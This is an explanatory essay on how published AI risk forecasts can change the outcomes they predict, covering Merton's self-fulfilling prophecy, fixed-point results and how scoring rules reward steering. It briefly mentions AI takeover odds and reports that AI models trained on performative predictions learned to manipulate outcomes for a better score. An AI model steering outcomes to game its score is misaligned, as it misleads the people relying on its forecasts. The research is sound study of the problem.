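# Can AI Risk Forecasters Stay Neutral When Their Forecasts Shape Policy?

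## What does it mean for a forecast to change what it forecasts?

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability and how likely it is to cause serious harm. Much of their work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Investors, AI companies and governments plan around these estimates, and those plans affect when AGI arrives and how dangerous it is. A forecast is self-affecting if publishing it changes the probability of the event it describes. Technical writers call such forecasts "reflexive" or "performative".

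Suppose that in 2027 a forecaster publishes a 40 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2035. Alarmed, the government passes strict laws on testing and licensing. By 2035, no catastrophe has happened. Was the forecast wrong?

The quiet years alone can't settle it. Someone who gives 40 percent expects the catastrophe to stay away six times in ten. The harder trouble is that "40 percent" could mean two different things. It could be a conditional forecast, the chance of catastrophe if nobody changes course. In that case the laws removed the condition, and the number never faced a test. Or it could be the chance all things considered, new laws included. Suppose the forecaster puts the risk at 40 percent without the laws and 5 percent with them, and thinks that publishing "40 percent" has an 80 percent chance of getting them passed. The all-things-considered risk is then 0.8 × 5 +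 0.2 × 40, which is 12 percent, and the published figure was more than three times too high on the day it appeared. But a published 12 percent might have frightened nobody. Then there would have been no laws, and the risk would have been 40 percent after all. (Whether some number stays correct after people react to it, a "fixed point", depends on how they react.)

In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy presents the conditional reading as the common-sense view of prevention. On that view, people who announce a catastrophe in order to avert it are describing what the future would have been without prevention, which is not prediction in the strict sense. His everyday example is the radio traffic report, which names the jammed roads so that drivers will avoid them. Dupuy himself, however, thinks a warning becomes credible only when people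 see the catastrophe as part of a fixed future. He admits that a prophet who manages this too well may lose sight of the aim of preventing it. He also quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" and thought it unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards.

That defence is fair to a forecaster whose warning people heeded, but every false alarmist can use it too. The two cases look the same from outside, because in both somebody gave a warning, people acted on it, and nothing happened. *J.L. Austin and the Book of Jonah* (1988) sums up the puzzle as "All good prophets are false prophets". The puzzle is at least as old as the Book of Jonah itself, in which the prophet announces the end of Nineveh, the announcement saves the city, and Jonah ends up looking like a fool.

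### Merton's bank

The standard vocabulary comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, whose paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) tells a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound, and much of its money is liquid. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank becomes insolvent. Merton insists that it would have survived for years without the rumour.

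Merton defines the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" which then makes the false belief come true. He worried most that the prophet would point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right all along, and he called the result a "reign of error". The AI case in 2035 has the opposite problem, because a good warning looks bad in hindsight if people heed it. A simple count of hits and misses therefore rewards forecasters whose bad forecasts fulfil themselves and penalizes those whose good warnings are heeded.

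Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy has to start out false. For AI, it helps to use a looser definition, in which a self-fulfilling forecast is any forecast that raises the chance of its own outcome. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2032 might be about right on its merits and still make that date more likely by attracting money and engineers.

The opposite is a self-defeating forecast, which lowers the chance of its own outcome. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" in a 1948 footnote that refers readers to his earlier paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). In that paper he argued that a public prediction becomes a new element in the situation and can divert events from the predicted course. His example was Karl Marx's forecast of ever deeper misery for workers, which helped inspire the labour movement that then slowed the trend. Other scholars have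 rediscovered the general idea several times. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and "bootstrapped induction" among the later names.

Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on how people react to it, not on whether it is gloomy or cheerful. Merton's bank rumour was gloomy, and it came true. In another of his cases, the belief that war between two countries is inevitable helps to produce the war, because each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones and the stockpiles grow. Different people can also react to the same forecast in opposite ways. A prediction of "dangerous AI by 2030" might push a legislature towards safety rules while pushing a rival government to build faster.

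In one case, Merton could tell after the fact that a belief had helped cause the behavior it described. White trade unionists in his day justified excluding Black workers from unions by saying they were strikebreakers. Merton replied that exclusion had left those workers with little other choice, and he pointed out that strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted them. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe cannot make a similar comparison, because they cannot observe a world in which nobody published the warning.

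### Eclipses, elections and races

Merton observes that predictions about Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. Publishing an eclipse forecast likewise does not change where the moon's shadow falls.

Many forecasts about people are nearly as harmless. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation about AI forecasting, the host gives the example of people guessing who the next Pope would be, when they had no way to affect the choice. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* adds a case where the people concerned can affect the outcome. Forecasters usually expect Liverpool to win, but the footballer Mohamed Salah doesn't conclude that he can stop scoring goals, because he knows the forecast already assumes that he will score.

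Elections are an intermediate case. A forecast of a landslide may keep some voters at home or send donors elsewhere, but millions of people decide the result, and most of them have other reasons for voting as they do. In an AI race, a handful of companies and governments decide how much to spend, what to release and what to permit, and each decides partly by guessing how fast the others are moving. A forecast of the race is therefore largely a forecast of what its own readers will do. They do read such forecasts; for example, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) brought the view that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year to readers of Defense One, a defence news site.

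Climate projections have a milder form of the same problem. Dupuy notes that about half the spread in estimates of warming by 2100 came from not knowing what people would do about emissions. Climate scientists can rely on physics for the other half, but nobody has an equally settled theory of how AI develops.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that advises policymakers, describes AGI forecasts as "inputs into a complex system that responds to expectations". Forecasts of early arrival bring in funding and talent and may speed up development, while forecasts of late arrival may slow it down by reducing investment or making people complacent. Sarma and colleagues cite as a precedent Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple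 of years. Chip makers turned it into a shared schedule because each firm expected to lose ground if it didn't keep up, and Gordon Moore came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because a shared timeline can help people coordinate safety research and regulation as well as investment.

Sarma and colleagues explain how a forecast can change what it forecasts and give one good historical case, but they don't measure how much AI forecasts have changed anything. They also list "regulatory urgency" among the things that may accelerate development, which looks doubtful because urgent regulators could just as well slow it. Their working method raises a small question about neutrality too. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, yet language models from OpenAI,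 Google and Anthropic wrote most of their prose, under the direction of RAND's researchers, who checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues report no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in any one direction.

### What AI forecasters publish, and who they are

The most common kind of forecast is a timeline, which estimates when AI will reach a stated level of ability, ideally as a probability for each year. Timelines depend heavily on how that level is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite one large survey in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A risk estimate gives the probability of some harm by some date. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, put the probability of an AI takeover near 50 percent over three years if AI labs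 take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). Scenarios, of which *AI 2027* is the best known, tell one possible future as a dated story.

The people behind the numbers fall into five rough groups:

- Researchers who answer surveys. They know the technology, though few of them forecast regularly.
- Users of forecasting platforms and prediction markets, such as the site Metaculus, who enter probabilities or place bets that the platform combines into one figure.
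- Specialist groups. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, made up of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions; the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updates its own timelines every quarter.
- Company leaders. Sarma and colleagues place some of them among the credible forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years.
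- Evaluators, who test what current models can do. METR, the most prominent, publishes estimates of how long a task an AI system can complete.

Evaluators may not think of themselves as forecasters, but others quickly turn their measurements into forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that many people revised their timelines after METR's report of November 2026.

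The groups also differ in how firmly they commit themselves. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the LEAP panel with the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*. LEAP counts a system as AGI when it beats the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost, and its median date is 2050. Benaich predicts only "AGI 2027" and doesn't define AGI, so it is hard to see how anyone could score the prediction, though it can still influence readers with money to invest.

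### What "neutral" can mean

When people ask whether a forecaster is neutral, they may be asking about any of these:

- Honest reporting: the published number is what the forecaster believes, with no shading for effect.
- Policy neutrality: the forecaster recommends no course of action.
- Neutral effect: publication does not favour one policy or outcome over another.

Forecasters can easily report honestly without being neutral on policy, or the reverse. Christiano gave his odds and, as Mowshowitz reports, called for a pause in AI development. If he believes his numbers, and there is no particular reason to doubt it, he reported honestly but was not neutral on policy. A government adviser who believes the risk is 20 percent, publishes 5 percent to keep markets calm, and recommends nothing would be neutral on policy but dishonest about the risk. The adviser's failure is probably harder to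 catch, because the document will seem detached.

Aiming for a neutral effect can even conflict with honesty. A forecaster who puts a risk at 20 percent, but expects readers to panic at that number, might publish 10 percent to get a proportionate response, which is shading even if the motive is good. Staying neutral on policy does not guarantee a neutral effect either. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said their scenario was not a recommendation, but they hoped it would start a conversation about how to steer toward a good future.

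A sincere forecast can still mislead readers if it leaves out the condition it depends on. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists sound more dire in the popular media than in their papers because publicly allowing for the action their warnings will provoke might remove the worry that drives it. The essay has no data to support this guess about their motives, but it shows how a forecaster can believe two numbers, one assuming people react to the warning and one assuming they don't, and publish whichever is more useful without stating its condition.

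The philosopher of science Hugh Lacey draws a related distinction between impartiality, which means accepting a theory only on the evidence and by rigorous standards, and neutrality, which means that people with any viable set of values can find accepted theories that serve their ends. Impartiality is close to honest reporting. Lacey's neutrality is less demanding than neutral effect, and perhaps more realistic. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept identical forecasts and draw different conclusions. A timeline of three years may lead the official to hurry the safety rules and the investor to buy data centres. The forecast is neutral in Lacey's sense because it is useful to both, but its effect depends on which of them has more power to act, which the forecaster cannot control.

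### Saying nothing

A forecaster who gives up on having a neutral effect might decide not to publish, but silence favours the policy already in place. In the invented case, if the forecaster withholds the 40 percent estimate, the government does not act and the risk stays at 40 percent. Publishing the estimate would have lowered the risk by 28 percentage points, to 12 percent.

A forecaster who fails to prevent a harm by staying silent may be less to blame than one who causes it by publishing, but silence still isn't neutral in effect, because publishing would have had different consequences. Publishing isn't always better. If the main readers were two rival governments and the forecast set off a race between them, the same comparison of consequences could favour withholding it.

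If cautious analysts keep quiet, policymakers will hear mostly from people with a reason to speak, including company leaders with products to sell. Selective silence is worse, because a group that publishes its alarming results and withholds the reassuring ones can give readers a false picture even if it reports every number honestly.

Warning a few officials in private also has an effect, because it determines who can act. This came up when Saffron Huang, who works on the social effects of AI, criticised *AI 2027* for making the future feel inevitable. By her account on the Reboot podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, replied that he did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted the scenario would have that much influence. He also said he preferred a broad public conversation to a few powerful people influencing events behind the scenes. Huang thought he was probably underrating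 his influence, and asked why the authors had not waited until they could release the scenario with their policy recommendations.

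## Can a forecast be accurate if publishing it moves the outcome?

In the hypothetical catastrophe warning, forecasts of 40 percent and 12 percent would both be wrong once published. A number between them might still be accurate after publication, and finding it takes a little notation.

If p is the probability the forecaster publishes, f(p) is the true probability of the event once p is public. Economists call f the response function. In the invented case, f(0.40) = 0.12 and f(0.12) = 0.40. If the chance of strict laws rises linearly from zero at a published forecast of 12 percent to 80 percent at a forecast of 40 percent, then publishing the midpoint, 26 percent, gives the laws a 40 percent chance of passing. The risk is 5 percent with the laws and 40 percent without them, so the overall risk is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 40 = 26 percent. This matches the forecast, which makes 26 percent a fixed point,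 where p = f(p).

An accurate public forecast exists in this example, 26 percent, but it is a poor choice for anyone who mainly wants to prevent the catastrophe. Publishing it leaves the risk at 26 percent, when an inaccurate forecast of 40 percent would cut the risk to 12 percent.

### The pencil in the square

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Two papers gave a formal reply in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with election forecasts that draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Both showed that if a tiny change in the published number never makes the true probability jump, then at least one fixed point exists, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after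 it is published.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents the proof as a drawing exercise. A square has the published number along the bottom and the true probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks every point where the two agree. Any response curve from the left edge to the right edge starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve is drawn without lifting the pencil, it must therefore touch the diagonal at some point, which is called a fixed point.

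Suppose a warning has a mild effect, so that publishing a forecast p makes the true risk f(p) = 0.5 − 0.4p. Publishing zero leaves the risk at 50 percent, and every extra 10 percentage points in the forecast lowers the risk by 4 points. The forecast is accurate when it equals the true risk, so p = 0.5 − 0.4p, which gives 1.4p = 0.5 and a forecast of about 35.7 percent.

The proof doesn't show how to find the number. If the event repeats, a forecaster could try to find it by repeatedly changing the forecast to match the true figure. In the mild-warning example, publishing 50 percent makes the true figure 30. Publishing 30 makes it 38, publishing 38 makes it 34.8, and the revisions converge on 35.7. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a theorem with the same logic for machine-learning models, whose repeated retraining converges if the world reacts weakly enough to each new model. In the invented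 case, the reaction is too strong for the revisions to converge. Publishing 40 makes the true figure 12, publishing 12 makes it 40 again, and the forecaster never reaches 26. A forecaster of a single AI catastrophe can't use this method, because there is no series of outcomes to learn from.

The forecaster therefore has to know f in advance. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this is a demanding requirement. Among other things, the forecaster must know how far readers will believe the forecast, because each degree of belief has its own fixed point. If readers react half as strongly in the mild-warning example, f becomes 0.5 − 0.2p and the correct forecast rises from 35.7 to 41.7 percent. Even if a correct public forecast exists, forecasters may never find it.

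Belief also depends on what readers think the forecaster wants. In a RAND paper, *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, Rochberg (1967) imagines a basketball game in which bookmakers favour team A by 8 points. A's coach tells A's players they will win by 15, and B's coach tells B's players they will win by 5. The players assume that a coach exaggerates by 5 to 10 points, subtract that, and end up near the bookmakers' figure. If B's coach made no prediction, the players would probably expect a heavy defeat. Readers presumably apply a similar discount to an AI risk forecaster known for campaigning. Two forecasters who publish the same probability can therefore face different response functions, so even one who cares only about accuracy has a reason to care about looking neutral.

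Grunberg and Modigliani proved only that if a correct private forecast is possible, one that nobody else hears, then a correct public one is possible too. They did not address whether anyone can make the private forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved model economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. For AI, even the private forecast is hard to make, since published dates for AGI include both 2027 and 2050. Errors of that size matter more than the few points by which a mild public reaction would shift a forecast.

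### A tripwire

Continuity can fail when a government acts only once a forecast reaches a threshold. Suppose the true risk is 60 percent if the government does nothing and 10 percent if it steps in, and it steps in whenever the published forecast is 30 percent or higher. Then f drops from 0.6 to 0.1 at p = 0.3. No published forecast can be correct, because any number below 30 percent leaves the true risk at 60 percent, and any number from 30 percent up lowers it to 10 percent.

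Every possible forecast can be wrong only if f, the event's probability once a forecast is published, drops suddenly at some point as the forecast rises. If f jumps only upwards, its curve still meets the diagonal, where the forecast equals the event's probability. This problem therefore arises only with self-defeating forecasts, where publishing a higher probability makes the event less likely.

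A government is unlikely to have so exact a threshold, so suppose instead that its chance of acting rises smoothly from zero at a forecast of 29 percent to certainty at 31 percent. Now f is continuous and the theorem applies. The fixed point is 30.2 percent, at which the government has about a 60 percent chance of acting. But forecasters could hardly use this number, because near it a one-point change in the published forecast moves the true risk by 25 points, and no AI forecaster knows a government's reactions that well.

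Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters who may randomise can always make forecasts that match outcomes on average, even when the response changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose that, in many separate cases, a government acts only if the forecast is at least 30 percent. The event happens 10 percent of the time when the government acts and 60 percent of the time when it doesn't. The forecaster publishes 30 percent in a randomly chosen 60 percent of cases and 29.9 percent in the rest. Overall, the event happens 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 30 percent of the time, so an auditor who treats 29.9 and 30 as the same forecast finds nothing wrong.

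This is close to useless as advice to AI forecasters. It requires many cases, and they have only one. It would also let the forecaster's random draw decide whether to regulate. Perdomo's paper is open about the limits of the approach. It shows that forecasts can pass every such test of calibration, meaning that events happen as often as predicted, and still give readers no information about which events will happen.

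### A race with two correct forecasts

Now suppose that a forecast can set off an arms race. If the published risk is below 50 percent, the rival developers stay calm and the true risk is 10 percent. If it is 50 percent or more, each concludes that the others are about to sprint, they all cut corners, and the true risk is 80 percent. So f is 0.1 below p = 0.5 and 0.8 from there up. (It may seem odd that a frightening number makes developers hurry. They might read it as a sign that powerful systems are near and that coming second is the greater danger.)

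Suppose developers stay calm if the published risk is 10 percent, which makes the risk 10 percent, and race if it is 80 percent, which makes it 80 percent. Either forecast would be correct once published and leave the forecaster with an honest record, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one. Nearly everyone would prefer the world with the 10 percent risk, but that is a value judgement, and a forecaster who claims to have no such preferences has no grounds for choosing either number. The forecaster could instead publish the response function itself, saying that the risk is 10 percent if developers stay calm and 80 percent if they race. This is honest, though developers may still respond to only one half of it.

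*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a smoother example, similar to Merton's bank. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. With the response curve chosen in the paper, 10, 60 and 90 percent are all fixed points. The 60 percent forecast is correct but unstable. If the newspaper publishes a number slightly above or below 60, the true risk moves even further in the same direction, so a newspaper that kept revising its forecast to match the true risk would drift to 10 or 90 percent.

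Palacio-Vera relates such cases to how people respond to what they expect others to do. "Trackers" do the same, as depositors do in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be jammed. If everyone in the model is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not, because the announcement determines what happens. Developers who would hold back only if their rivals did are trackers. To the extent that AI development works like this, forecasters have more influence over whether they are right than Grunberg and Modigliani's cautious conclusion suggests, and more responsibility for the result.

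### What the Brier score rewards

So far we have assumed that the forecaster wants to be right. Forecasting contests try to encourage this with a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they state what they believe. The most common is the Brier score. In its penalty form, where lower is better, a forecaster who assigns an event probability p scores (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't.

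If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Multiplying out and regrouping gives

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part measures the forecaster's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when q is one half. The score works for rain because the forecast doesn't change q, so the forecaster can reduce only the first part, and the best report is p = q.

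When publication moves the outcome, q becomes f(p), and the forecaster can shrink the second part too, by nudging the world towards something easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering", as opposed to "learning". In the mild-warning example, with f(p) = 0.5 − 0.4p, the expected penalty is

p² + (0.5 − 0.4p)(1 − 2p) = 1.8p² − 1.4p + 0.5.

The slope of the expected score, 3.6p − 1.4, is zero at p = 0.389. A forecaster who wants the best score therefore publishes 38.9 percent, knowing that the true probability will then be 34.4 percent. The honest forecast of 35.7 percent scores slightly worse because the exaggerated one frightens people into a little more caution, which moves the event's probability further from 50 percent.

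A bandwagon makes things much worse. Let f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, so that the truth follows the forecast most of the way. The only fixed point is 0.5. The expected penalty is

p² + (0.2 + 0.6p)(1 − 2p) = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p²,

which is highest at exactly p = 0.5. The one honest report is the worst available, and the best are 0 and 1. Someone who announces that the event is certain makes it 80 percent likely and earns a better score than someone who tells the truth.

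| Response | Published | True probability | Error part | Unpredictability part | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild warning | 0.357 (honest) | 0.357 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| Mild warning | 0.389 (best score) | 0.344 | 0.002 | 0.226 | 0.228 |
| Bandwagon | 0.5 (honest) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bandwagon | 0 or 1 (best score) | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Tripwire | 0.29 | 0.6 | 0.096 | 0.24 | 0.336 |
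| Tripwire | 0.30 (best score) | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

In the tripwire case, no report is honest, and a forecaster scores best by reporting the lowest number that makes the government act. A forecaster who is only trying to score well will therefore trigger the policy, even without caring whether it is adopted.

The distortion is small when publishing a forecast has little effect on the outcome. At a best-scoring report between 0 and 1, where f is smooth, the gap between the published and the true probability equals the slope of f times the report's distance from one half. In the mild-warning example that is 0.4 × 0.111, or 4.4 points. If the slope were only 0.05, a forecaster publishing 20 percent would be off by 1.5 points. Election polls may well have slopes that small, since a review that Rochberg cites found no evidence that publishing them had a large net effect on results. The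 reward for shading in the mild-warning example is also only about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which seems too little to lead anyone to distort an AI forecast. The bandwagon and the tripwire are more serious, but they require a forecaster with a great deal of influence.

### Can a better score fix it?

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, tried adding an auditor who may catch and fine forecasters for misreporting, and who is more likely to catch a large lie than a small one. In Chan's "drift" model, the event has some initial probability, and publishing a forecast pulls the true probability part of the way towards the published number. The bandwagon above is a drift model with an initial probability of one half and a pull of 0.6.

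Chan proved that however heavy the fine, no strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy, unless the initial probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. The reason is that a very small lie almost never leads to a fine, while its benefit from steering grows in direct proportion to the lie. For the Brier score there is an exact formula. If the initial probability is r, the pull is a, and k measures the weight of the expected fine, the best report is

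r + a(2r − 1) / (k + 2 − 4a),

cut off at 0 and 1, as long as k is greater than 4a − 2. Take r = 0.7 and a = 0.25. Without audits the forecaster publishes 0.80, and with k = 9 the best report is 0.71. So audits can make the lie small. If the pull is above one half and nobody audits, the formula no longer applies and the best report is an extreme one, as in the bandwagon.

Chan also tried a "reversion" model, in which extreme forecasts move the true probability towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. In this model, forecasters shade their forecasts in the opposite direction. A reader who knows that a forecaster is trying to maximise a score, but doesn't know how the forecast affects the outcome, can't tell which way to correct the number.

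Chan proposes paying forecasters a flat fee whatever happens and relying on audits alone, so that they have nothing to gain by steering the outcome. As Chan admits, the auditor needs some idea of the true probability, and there is no agreed figure for an AI catastrophe. An auditor could still compare a published number with the forecaster's private notes and messages, much as Chan suggests subpoenaing a financial institution's documents. This would test whether the forecaster reported their belief honestly, but not whether the belief was well founded.

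Oesterheld and colleagues asked more generally whether any proper scoring rule could make the best-scoring report a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after it is published, or nearly one. Their motive was partly AI safety, since some researchers have proposed building "oracle" systems that only answer questions. For events with two outcomes, a scoring rule can bring the best report as close to the truth as desired, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the world reacts. But the stakes become so uneven as to be absurd, and a human expert might have millions of dollars at stake on accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that achieves the goal has this defect.

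When a forecast covers three or more outcomes and publishing it can change which one occurs, no scoring rule guarantees that the best-scoring report is accurate. For any rule, some reaction within the limit on its strength makes that report wrong by more than a certain amount, and that amount grows with the strength of the reaction. This result applies to AI timelines that move the dates they predict, because a timeline spreads probability over many years. It doesn't cover an estimate of whether a catastrophe will happen, which has only two outcomes.

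They also simulated how far the best-scoring report falls from the truth, using five outcomes, the Brier score and 1,000 randomly generated responses to the forecast, of which 948 ran to completion. The average distance was 0.100, which is about the result of being 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another. In half of the runs, the distance was between 0.042 and 0.138. The simulated responses were simplified, random and all linear, and there is no reason to think that governments and investors react that way. But the simulation does show that sizeable errors can occur without a specially contrived case.

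A rule that secures honest reports may still reward some fixed points more than others. In the race example, honest forecasts of 10 and 80 percent carry expected Brier penalties of 0.09 and 0.16, so a forecaster trying to get the best score publishes 10. If racing led to a 95 percent risk instead, the expected penalty for the honest high forecast would be about 0.05, and the forecaster would score better by publishing it and starting the race. In the bank example, honest forecasts of 10 and 90 percent carry the same expected penalty, so the forecaster scores equally well whether the forecast saves the bank or ruins it.

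Oesterheld and colleagues found some other arrangements that avoid this reward for steering. In one, the forecaster adjusts the forecast while treating the current true probability as fixed, lets the world react, then adjusts again. Another, in their model, is a prediction market in which each trader has little weight. When these processes settle, they end at or near a fixed point. Which fixed point they reach depends on where they start, so in a race, early rumours would determine the result, even though the forecaster was trying to avoid choosing one.

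### Forecasting each branch

The most natural solution is to publish a separate forecast for each policy response instead of a single number. In the tripwire case, the forecaster can say that the risk is 60 percent if the government does nothing and 10 percent if it steps in. Both statements stay correct whatever the government does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) works out when this approach succeeds. In its stylised Covid-19 example, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always prevents that outcome. No single number can be right in this case, but a pair of forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can be.

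The forecast must affect the outcome only through the action. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only what affects what, and not how strongly, only this condition guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists. Climate scientists publish conditional forecasts that give temperatures for each path of emissions, and we can reasonably assume that the climate responds to the emissions and not to the report.

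Forecasting AI risk separately with and without a licensing law doesn't fully solve the problem, because publishing the forecasts can also affect the risk in other ways. An alarming pair of forecasts may lead to a law, but it may also attract investors, hurry a rival government or persuade engineers to change jobs. Suppose the forecast is a 10 percent risk if the law passes, but even with the law in place, publication speeds up foreign developers and raises the risk to 15 percent. Publishing the forecast would then have made it inaccurate. The forecaster can add conditions for investment and for foreign governments, but three yes-or-no conditions already require eight forecasts, which is more than most readers will take in.

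Rewarding honest conditional forecasts is harder than making them. In a "decision market", an idea that *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) credits to the economist Robin Hanson, experts forecast what would happen under each policy, and the decision-maker uses those forecasts to choose one. The obvious rule is to pick the policy with the best predicted outcome. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that because only one policy will be adopted, only one of the forecasts can be checked against an outcome, so an ordinary proper scoring rule no longer makes honest forecasting the experts' best strategy.

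Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that a forecaster can sometimes get a better expected score by lying when the forecasts determine which policy is adopted. To apply their numbers to AI policy, suppose licensing would lead to a good outcome with probability 50 percent and voluntary standards with probability 25 percent, and the government adopts whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster honestly reports 50 and 25, the government chooses licensing, and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20 for licensing and an honest 25 for voluntary standards, the government chooses voluntary standards, and the expected penalty is 0.19. The false forecast is never scored because licensing is never tried, and the government ends up with the worse policy because its outcome was easier to predict.

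Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably lead a decision-maker who acts on one forecaster's predictions to the best action. Boeken and colleagues add a broader impossibility result for ordinary scoring rules. In some of their cases, a forecaster can score better by lying even about the scenario that occurs.

In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed randomising the decision as a remedy. The government takes every action with at least some probability and divides the forecaster's penalty by the probability of the action it took. If it chooses the option with the better forecast 90 percent of the time and the other option 10 percent of the time, the penalty for licensing has an expected weight of 0.9 × (1/0.9) = 1, and so does the penalty for voluntary standards. The forecaster therefore can't lower the expected penalty by steering the government,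 only by forecasting each option accurately. In the example, the expected penalty is now 0.44 for the honest pair and 0.53 for the dishonest pair.

The mathematics is sound, but it requires the decision-maker to take the bad option one time in ten. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that the decision-maker can give the promising actions high probabilities, as long as forecasters trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. But if a bad action has a one in a thousand chance, its score is multiplied by a thousand. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, doubts that people can commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, or would know the exact probabilities they were using. No legislature will decide at random whether to permit a technology that it thinks might kill everyone.

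Hudson's own solution is to make forecasters compete. Two or more forecasters each receive their own score minus the average score of the others. If one steers the government towards an easy-to-predict policy, the rivals' scores improve just as much, so steering brings no advantage. Suppose both forecasters in the licensing example give the false 20 percent. The government picks voluntary standards, and both end up with zero. If one then reported the true 50 percent, a government that goes by the more favourable forecast for each policy would switch to licensing. The honest forecaster would come out 0.09 ahead, so the shared lie wouldn't last. In toy experiments, Hudson also found that training AI models this way removed manipulation they had already learned.

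This approach seems more practical than the lottery because it needs only rival forecasters, and AI has many. But the main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and cares only about the score. The approach also only weakly rewards honesty about the policies not taken, although a rival can exploit a large enough lie. Hudson describes a stricter version in which the decision-maker takes whichever action the forecasters disagree about, which would be a reckless way to choose between AI policies.

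Boeken and colleagues propose two more fixes. The decision-maker can pay forecasters mainly according to how well things turn out, with a small bonus for accuracy. Forecasters then report honestly because they share the decision-maker's goals, but this also means they aren't neutral about the outcome. Alternatively, the decision-maker can estimate how unpredictable the event was and subtract that part of the penalty, so that forecasters gain nothing by steering towards a more predictable outcome. For the Brier score, this requires at least two observed outcomes under each action taken, which won't be available for human extinction.

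Most of this work assumes that forecasters don't care which policy is adopted, but people who forecast AI risk usually do. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* constructs scoring rules for experts with a stake in the decision, so the problem can be solved in theory. These rules work only if the reward outweighs whatever the expert hopes to gain from the policy, and a few hundredths of a Brier point won't outweigh that for someone who believes a law would prevent a catastrophe.

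Conditional forecasts also leave the forecaster to choose the conditions. One analyst may publish the risk with and without a licensing law, while another publishes it with and without a Chinese lead in AI. Both can be honest, but each makes a different policy seem like the one to decide on. Rochberg observed that "If A isn't done, then B will happen" is often more a call to action than a forecast, and that it can be shorthand for much weaker claims, such as that B would become more probable or that B will probably happen anyway.

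In the tripwire case, a forecaster who badly wants the government to act could publish 90 percent instead of 60 if the government does nothing, and an honest 10 percent if it acts. If the government does act, only the honest forecast can be scored.

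## Have published AI forecasts changed investment, the race or the law?

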